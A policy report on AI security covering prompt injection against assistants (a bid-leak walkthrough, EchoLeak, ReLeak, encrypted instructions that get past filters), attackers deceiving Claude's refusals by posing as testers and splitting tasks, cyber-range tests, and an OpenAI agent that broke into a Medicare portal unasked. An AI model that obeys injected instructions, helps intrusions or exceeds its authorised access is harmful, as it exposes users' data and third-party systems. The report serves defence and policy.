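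Models can also reproduce parts of their training data. If that data includes customer records or private emails, prompting the model with the right opening words may make it repeat a passage from them. Vassilev and colleagues describe results in which certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attributed it to the wrong person. For some models, a small set of fixed questions also recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions that application developers had written.

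Normal access rules offer little protection for text that a model has memorised. A company can delete a row from a database or restrict who reads it, but a memorised passage is spread across many weights and has no access list. It is safer to keep confidential records out of training and let the system look them up when an authorised user asks. The system then needs strict rules on who may see which file, and it becomes exposed to prompt injection.

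### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Before a language model answers, the surrounding software combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one long text. The model then generates a likely continuation, token by token. Nothing in this process reliably separates real instructions from text in a document that is only worded like an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by writing instructions into text that the system will later read.

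Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into the fields of a web form. The remedy was to send the database the command and the user's data separately, so that it could never run the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent remedy. Its example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The model receives that sentence and the recruiter's own request in the same form, as tokens.

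Developers can label outside text as data, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, and filter out suspicious passages. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction. In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Adversa showed that attackers could get past filters by encrypting the instructions on a web page and placing the key beside them. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the filters found no readable command, but Elon Musk's Grok assistant decrypted the text while summarising the page and leaked the user's data. The attack still worked in August, although Adversa had reported it in June.

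David C recommends designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. When a model processes text from a stranger, its permissions should drop to those the stranger would have. A company would not let a stranger search its files, so its assistant should not be able to search them while it reads a stranger's email.

### From a hostile email to a leaked bid

Suppose an engineering firm is bidding to repair a bridge. Its office assistant can read employees' email, search shared files and send messages.

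1. An outsider emails Anna, a project manager. Below a polite enquiry is hidden text addressed to the assistant, asking for the firm's bid price.
2. Anna never opens the email. The next day she asks the assistant to summarise the week's messages about the bridge.
3. The software retrieves those messages, including the hostile one, and combines them with Anna's question in one text for the model.
4. The model treats the hidden text as part of the task and produces a command to search the shared files for the price. The software runs the search with Anna's permissions.
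5. The model then produces a command to send the price to an outside address, and the software sends it. Anna receives a normal summary.

The email contained no malicious program, and nobody stole a password. The file server received a valid request from an account that had permission to read the bid, so neither a virus scanner nor a login check would have stopped the attack.

| Possible check | Step | Would it have stopped the leak? |
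|---|---|---|
| Filter incoming text for hidden instructions | 3 | Perhaps, depending on the wording |
| Remove access to confidential files while outside email is in the text | 4 | Yes, because the search would fail |
| Ask Anna before sending anything to a new address | 5 | Yes, if she reads the request before approving it |
| Block every automatic route out, including links and images | 5 | Yes, if the block has no gaps |
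| Keep a log of searches and messages | After 5 | No, but the firm could find out what it lost |

Removing file access at step 4 is the most reliable check because it does not depend on recognising the attack or on Anna's attention. However, it makes the assistant less useful, since Anna would have to look up any confidential file needed to answer a supplier's email herself.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a simple test for such designs. Data theft becomes easy when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The firm's assistant had all three, and removing any one would have prevented this leak.

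### Repeated leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold assistant of this kind, has access to an organisation's emails, chats and files. In 2025 the company Aim Security discovered a flaw in it that became known as EchoLeak. A single email from outside the organisation could make Copilot leak data without the victim clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links. The attack put the data in the address of an image, which the software loaded automatically through a Microsoft domain that the security rules allowed.

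Microsoft fixed the flaw before its public disclosure in June 2025 and knew of no attack on customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Customers did not need to install a patch because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

But similar flaws kept appearing. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an attack, found by the security company Varonis, that could steal emails and login codes after one click. Varonis also found another chain of flaws, CoSnitch, which Microsoft had patched by August, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

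On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs published three more attacks under the name ReLeak, again using an email that the victim never has to open. The email took effect when the user made an ordinary request to Copilot, and the data left through an image address, a link in a saved file or program code. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November and that Cato knew of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since the team's earlier discovery. This history fits David C's argument, because Microsoft could block each route the data took but the model still received instructions and data together.

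Other companies' products have the same weakness. Researchers found a similar leak in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research when it was connected to a Gmail account, and the attack worked in every repeated test. The outgoing request came from the research service itself, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that placed hostile text in the description of a €0.02 transfer. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the digital bank's assistant could deliver a convincing fraudulent message. Vissers and Van hamme's company sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising such flaws.

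Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers testing products, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign", which usually means a series of real attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents. This is a reason to expect real attacks, but a confirmed theft from a named victim would be much stronger evidence.

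### Ranking the risks

Officials can rank these attacks by the access an attacker needs and the damage a successful attack could do, then use the quality of the evidence to choose a response. Combining all three into one score would be a mistake, because a risk with weak evidence is uncertain and may still be large. Strong evidence justifies paying for protection now, and governments have good reason to pay for tests when a danger is serious but the evidence for it is weak.

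The order below is a judgement for a government whose public services use bought-in AI assistants.

| Rank | Attack | Access needed | Possible damage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Sending an email or publishing a page | Anything the assistant can read or do | Repeated demonstrations in deployed products |
| 2 | Supply-chain tampering | Entering a supplier, or persuading users to download a bad file | Many customers at once | Real intrusion at Hugging Face; persistent backdoors in research |
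| 3 | Weight theft | The developer's servers or keys | Permanent loss of control over the model | Partial extraction in research; exposed secrets at OpenAI |
| 4 | Poisoned web data | Getting pages into a developer's collection | Hidden behaviour in every copy of the model | Experiments with models of up to 13 billion weights |
| 5 | Extraction through questions | A user account | Whatever the model memorised or was told | Research on real models |

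Which attacks matter most depends on the system and the country. A government that hosts a frontier developer might rank theft of model weights first, because a single theft could permanently release a dangerous model. A water company that uses AI only to forecast demand from its own sensors faces little risk from prompt injection, because its model reads no outside text. The company's main concern is that someone could falsify the sensor readings.

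## Measuring how AI strengthens cyberattacks

Attackers can also use AI against computers that don't run AI. A water company whose forecasting model reads no outside text still has office computers, remote connections and suppliers, and AI may help someone break into any of them. How quickly the company has to patch and what a government should ask of it depend partly on how much AI helps attackers.

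### The steps of a cyberattack

An intrusion into an organisation's network usually has five steps, whether a person or a program carries them out.

| Step | What the attacker has to do | What AI speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Learn which of the target's computers are reachable and what software they run | Surveying many targets at the same time |
| Find a weakness | Identify an unpatched flaw, a weak password or a person to deceive | Reading code, comparing software with lists of known flaws, writing convincing messages |
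| Exploit it | Turn the weakness into working access | Writing and correcting the exploit |
| Spread | Move from the first computer to more valuable ones | Mapping the network and working out what each stolen password opens |
| Reach the goal | Copy, change or lock the data | Sorting large amounts of stolen material |

Skilled attackers did all of this before AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, Britain's NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

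### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

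Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the operators told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude then surveyed the targets, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from surveying to breaking in and which data to take.

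Anthropic describes one sequence in which Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one operator could supervise about two dozen intrusions at once.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the attackers' tactical work, based on the number and speed of requests, which reached several operations per second. This estimate does not show how many of the intrusions the attackers could have managed without AI. They relied mostly on freely available security tools. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

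Anthropic could see only the use of its own model, and it did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot easily check its account. The account is still good evidence that a well-resourced group could use a 2025 model to automate most of the routine work of an intrusion.

### How evaluators test models

Evaluators compare how dangerous models are by giving each one the same tasks under controlled conditions. Real cases cannot support this comparison because the targets and the attackers' skills differ from case to case.

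| Type of test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws | Make a program crash, given a description of a flaw in it | Finding the flaw |
| Writing exploits | Use a known flaw to take control of a program | Finding the flaw, reaching a victim's computer |
| Capture the flag | Break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text | Combining many steps across a network |
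| Cyber range | Take over a simulated network of many computers | Usually the first break-in, and defenders who respond |

CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in software, and it includes 1,507 of them. A crash counts only if the patched version of the program does not also crash, which confirms that the model used the right flaw. ExploitBench tests exploit writing with 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. It gives partial credit on a 16-level scale, and the top level means that the model can run any code.

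Cyber ranges are the tests that come closest to a real intrusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, a corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Long attack chains are hard to complete because a single failure can end the attack. If each of 32 steps had a 90% chance of success and the model could not retry, it would complete the chain 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would complete the chain 52% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump in capability when a model is tested on a cyber range.

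Scores also depend on the computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget, performance rose by a similar amount, and they saw no point at which the gains stopped. A low score may only mean that the evaluator set the budget too low.

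### Tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Its failure on Cooling Tower was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

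AISI soon tested a newer version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. A government's assessment of a model can therefore become outdated without a new product release if the model is assessed only at launch.

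These networks were small and weakly defended, and the model started with access to them. Nobody watched for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks by itself once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones.

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

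There is good evidence for the direction of the trend, but less for its exact rate. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test had become too easy to measure the limits of the model's abilities.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic announced a leap in two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence on both skills and reached a different conclusion about each.

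Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Even the low end of the interval puts Mythos Preview ahead of the trend, so the jump was real, though its size is uncertain. Some sceptics saw no difference between the two models because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

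No comparable test existed for finding unknown flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at the results of companies using the model on their own software. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

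Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite human researchers.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That can matter a great deal to a small team, since a person has to check every report before anyone writes a patch.

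### Zero Energy and other recent tests

AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, addresses one of the objections to the earlier ranges. Its builders gave the network stronger security controls and did not deliberately plant a way through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models still took over the network without human help.

| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
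|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, a price that would hardly deter even a small criminal group.

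Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network but much weaker evidence about others. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help.

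Separate tests measure how much the safeguards reduce the danger. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, although repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice and block the account.

Other evaluators' results suggest that some targets are still too hard for AI models. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on hard ones rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

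A model's score also depends on the software used with it. The American defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between the models. Officials who restrict only the top-ranked model may therefore gain less than the ranking suggests.

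Safeguards and restrictions also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises an AISI comparison in which open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned against using the result to predict whether open models would also match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap holds, defenders have roughly half a year after a new attacking skill appears before it becomes freely available.

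### The race between patching and attack

Faster exploit writing matters because of the gap between the publication of a patch and its installation. If both times run from the day the patch comes out, then:

days exposed = days to patch − days until an exploit exists, but never less than zero.

Suppose a company installs patches 30 days after their release. The figures below are illustrative.

| Days to patch | Days until an exploit exists | Days exposed |
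|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 30 | 1 | 29 |
| 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a company takes 30 days to patch a vulnerability and attackers need 25 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, almost six times as long, even though the company patches as fast as before. Halving the patching time to 15 days still leaves it exposed for 14. The company would have to patch within six days to bring its exposure back to five days, and within one day to eliminate it.

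If an attacker discovers the flaw before the software's maker does, the exploit time is negative. If attackers start exploiting a flaw ten days before the patch is released, a company that installs the patch within one day is still exposed for 11 days. Fast patching cannot prevent the first ten days of exposure, so the company also needs to limit what an intruder can reach.

AI can also speed up patching, but some steps more than others. A model can help the vendor write a patch and help the customer test it, but a hospital still cannot restart its systems during an operation, and a chemical plant still has to stop before an engineer can update a valve controller. Patching may therefore still take 30 days for operational technology, even if it falls to one day for office computers.

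The number of flaws matters too. Ten flaws a month with five days of exposure each add up to 50 flaw-days. If AI-assisted searching raises the number to 30, the company has to cut exposure to about 1.7 days per flaw to keep the total from rising. The number of flaws being found is already increasing. In a speech reported in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies now correct hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, received more than a thousand patches for flaws in one month.

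After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The second step is probably easier for many operators. Someone already inside the network can still attack a machine that outsiders cannot reach, but the company has more time to patch it.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

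Defenders have the advantage of owning their systems. A software maker can search its complete source code before release, while an outsider often has only the finished program. One fix can also protect every customer. When AISI used several frontier models to attack its own systems, every model found something worth patching, so a defender may not need the most capable model.

The curl result also supports the defenders' case. If earlier tools had already removed nearly everything Mythos Preview could find, heavily checked software may have few flaws left that current AI can detect. A stronger model could still find a new kind of flaw.

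This argument depends on defenders having good models no later than attackers do, on makers having enough staff to check and correct what the models find, and on customers installing the patches. It works best for products like a browser that updates itself overnight, and badly for an old hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. At a power company, for example, a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a control room may cause the blackout it was meant to prevent, so managers want tests and human approval first. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try another target. Attackers also need only one weakness, such as a machine that nobody has updated.

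Attackers keep their advantage only while many systems remain unpatched and defenders have to wait for human approval. They also need access to a capable model, which they can get if safeguards fail or open-weight models are good enough.

Evidence from real attacks began to change in late 2026. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but as late as 3 November experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally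 resold access to commercial ones.

The two November statements are compatible. Attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more of the newly discovered flaws, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. For now, AI seems to hurt organisations that neglect basic maintenance far more than those that do it. A government can prioritise help for its worst-maintained essential services without settling the wider dispute.

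### The Medicare breach

An AI agent can also break into a system when nobody has asked it to. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

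The agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. The direct harm was therefore limited to the unauthorised access and the cost of dealing with it. A criminal could have used the same flaw.

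Information about the breach travelled much more slowly than the agent:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
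| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator have now been informed |

For 83 days after the agent used the flaw, OpenAI did not tell the system's owner that it existed. In terms of the patching calculation, the exploit came first, and the time to patch had not yet begun. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

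The agent did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but a filter that looks only for malicious requests would probably have passed this harmless question about medical spending. Limits on the agent's actions would have been more useful, such as blocking its access to the open internet or stopping it when it began to probe a server. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency had warned in August that agents may achieve an objective through shortcuts that conflict with the user's intention, and recommended that a person review and approve their actions (ASD, 2026).

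Like OpenAI's models, those from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, as Martin reported in September. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit this kind of AI-driven incident. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider its wider implications. The review also judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that Australia consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed deadlines.

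## Making AI security a G7 priority and dividing the work

OpenAI is American, and the Medicare portal its agent entered belonged to an Australian agency. Australia could fix its own server, but it had no say over how OpenAI tested its models or when OpenAI reported the breach. G7 governments face the same difficulty with each other's companies, and they respond mainly by writing joint texts. Between May and November 2026 they issued five that deal with AI security. In these texts, officials have explained why the subject matters but settled much less about who should do what.

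### The reasons governments give

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in its declaration of 27 May, linked cyber threats to national security and economic resilience. Its economic reasoning is clearest on small and medium-sized firms, which it calls the backbone of the global economy. It regards a cyberattack on them as a systemic risk, meaning a risk to the whole economy as well as to the victim. The term makes more sense for an attack that reaches thousands of these firms at once through software they all use than for an attack on a single firm, where it would be an exaggeration.

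The case for treating cyberattacks as a national security matter predates the current concern about AI. A G7 communiqué of November 2025 described cybercrime as a danger to "national and public security, economic stability, and critical infrastructure" and raised the concern that foreign states use criminals as proxies. If a gang that locks a hospital's computers is working for a foreign government, the attack is a matter for both the police and the security services. The digital ministers added a concern about weapons in May 2026, when they warned that malicious actors could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

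Another reason is that the risks cross borders. According to 春夏冬, who relies on the Japanese government's provisional translation, the chair's statement of 20 October records the French presidency's view that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, so their risks are global by nature. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a separate declaration from outside the G7, contains almost the same sentence. Its signatories add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

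This is a good argument for cooperation, but a weaker one for cooperation through the G7. The group includes the United States, home of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and several of the countries that buy most from them. It doesn't include China or Australia. When the digital ministers met in October, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only the discussion on protecting minors online. Only the G7 members and the OECD discussed a risk that the chair called global.

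The digital ministers also have a commercial reason to prioritise AI security. After their meeting of 29 May, they issued a declaration describing secure, responsible and trustworthy AI as a foundation for innovation, trust and adoption (G7, 2026). An engineering firm that fears its AI assistant will leak a bid may decide not to install one, and the country then loses any productivity gain it would have brought. Security is therefore a condition for growth, so an economics ministry can support it more easily.

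Promoting AI adoption can also conflict with security. Each new AI system gives attackers another target, and the same ministers want small firms, which often have no security staff, to use more AI. They also promise a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks, which is likely to rule out measures that would slow developers down. The cybersecurity agencies' answer is to put more of the burden on vendors. A small firm needs less money and expertise to protect itself if the products it buys are already secure.

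### The reasons that outsiders infer

The AI passages of the May and June texts don't list competition with China among their reasons. The foreign ministers named China in November, but only in connection with its support for Russia and its activity east of Taiwan, according to 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言 中国の対ロ支援を非難、台湾東方の活動に懸念 拉致の即時解決も要求* (2026), a Japanese news report on their declaration. The connection between China and AI security comes mostly from journalists and analysts. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, for example, points out that wider access to advanced models would help G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

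Some evidence supports this. Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the G7 leaders promised in June to address "technology leakage", though they did not name a country. But while rivalry with China explains why the ministers wanted good models for defence, it does not explain their concern in October about models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, since the best-known cases that summer involved American models.

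Dependence on US companies is easier to document. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June. According to B.T., it announced four days later that it was closing access because the US government required it, on security grounds, to keep foreigners out. The Evian summit opened two days after that. The other G7 countries had just learned that the US government could cut off a tool their companies were using, and the leaders discussed a trusted-partner scheme that would restore some access. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both have an interest in letting citizens and companies use the best models safely.

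Von der Leyen came close to naming dependence on American companies as the reason. The joint texts do not mention it, and could hardly have done so, because the United States had to agree to them. Some passages are consistent with the concern. The digital ministers want "access to a greater diversity of models" through open-source AI, and they welcomed a meeting of competition authorities on computing power, data, energy and talent. A country might want these things for ordinary commercial reasons too.

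The G7 members all want fewer attacks, but their interests differ on access to the models, which the United States can restrict and the others would like to use. This probably helps explain why the 2026 texts are more specific about threats than about remedies.

### What the five texts decide

Diplomats choose the verbs in G7 texts carefully. "We will" commits the signatories to do something. "We ask" gives a task to another body, and "we encourage" only suggests one. Ministers who "welcome" or "commend" a piece of work approve of it, whereas "we note" only records that the work exists. The type of text also matters, because all members agree on a joint declaration, while a chair's statement is usually the chair's own account of a meeting.

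| Date in 2026 | Text | Strongest action on AI security |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Declaration of the Cybersecurity Working Group | Makes AI one of four priorities and plans a second meeting in the autumn |
| 29 May | Declaration of the digital ministers | Commits them to start talks on comparing AI risk assessments |
| 17 June | Economic statement of the leaders | Asks financial officials to discuss AI and the Cyber Expert Group to share more information |
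| 20 October | Chair's statement after the digital ministers' online meeting | Records a need for a coordinated approach and lists options |
| 9–10 November | Joint declaration of the foreign ministers | Promises further discussion |

On 27 May, the cybersecurity agencies set out to promote "a shared understanding" of the risks to and from advanced AI. They list poisoned models, compromised software suppliers and the theft of sensitive data as risks to AI. They also expect attackers to automate more of their work. They mainly advise improving ordinary security by following basic principles, modernising systems and focusing patches on the most critical vulnerabilities.

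None of this requires members to act. The agencies write that regulation, policies or guidance can help "as appropriate", and that countries "could look to" existing standards on AI security. They also commended two finished documents, one of which lists the minimum contents of a software bill of materials for AI. The second meeting was to complete the year's work before the United States took over as chair.

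The group's other three priorities are telecommunications, small and medium-sized firms, and the move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers that could decrypt data stolen today. Canada negotiated the group's first publication on that move, a statement that ANSSI's *G7* (2026) describes as practical guidance for technical managers in medium-sized and large companies.

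On 29 May, the digital ministers put secure AI first among four priorities, ahead of AI adoption, the resilience of the digital sector and the protection of minors. Their language on security is mostly mild. They "recognize" that AI systems can have design flaws and vulnerabilities and that attackers can misuse them. They "commend" the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. They only "note" France's work on a policy paper about AI agents, although agents caused the summer's most serious incidents.

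The ministers' firmest promise is to start discussions on making AI risk assessments easier to compare. These are to include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies that test AI. Governments can't act together on test results they can't compare. Scores depend so heavily on how a test is set up that two institutes could test the same model in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous. The ministers did not set a date for a common method.

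They also planned further exchanges between national experts on detecting AI-generated content. This work is more relevant to fraud, such as imitating a bank employee's voice, than to protecting AI systems.

**17 June.** The leaders' AI passage consists of three sentences in the economic statement that the G7 published at the end of the Evian summit:

- They ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. The discussion should also consider productivity and jobs.
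- They ask the Cyber Expert Group to improve information sharing and identify best practices, again "as appropriate".
- They encourage more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

Press coverage made the G7 leaders' statement sound firmer than it was. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders would task officials with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. In the statement, the leaders asked for discussion but set no deadline and did not require a report back.

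The passage is also narrow. The leaders gave a task only to financial officials, not to the digital ministers or the diplomats of the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, and the passage does not mention power, water or hospitals. Finance may have come first because it already had a standing group of cyber specialists. Finance also had the most visible follow-up. After the finance ministers met in October, Japan's finance minister said that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

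On 20 October, the digital ministers met again, this time online, to discuss only AI security and the protection of minors. According to 春夏冬, the chair's statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model. The second covers misuse by malicious actors for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

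"AI security" had thus come to mean more than the cybersecurity of AI systems. A model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous even without an attacker, and many researchers would call that a question of AI safety. The wider meaning matters in practice because a cybersecurity agency knows how to protect a server but may have nobody who can judge whether a model will follow its instructions.

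The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage to identify, assess and reduce risks, including before a model goes on the market. They also saw a need for a common approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The May declaration has no comparable passage on incidents. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches had come to light in the meantime, which suggests that they influenced the discussion.

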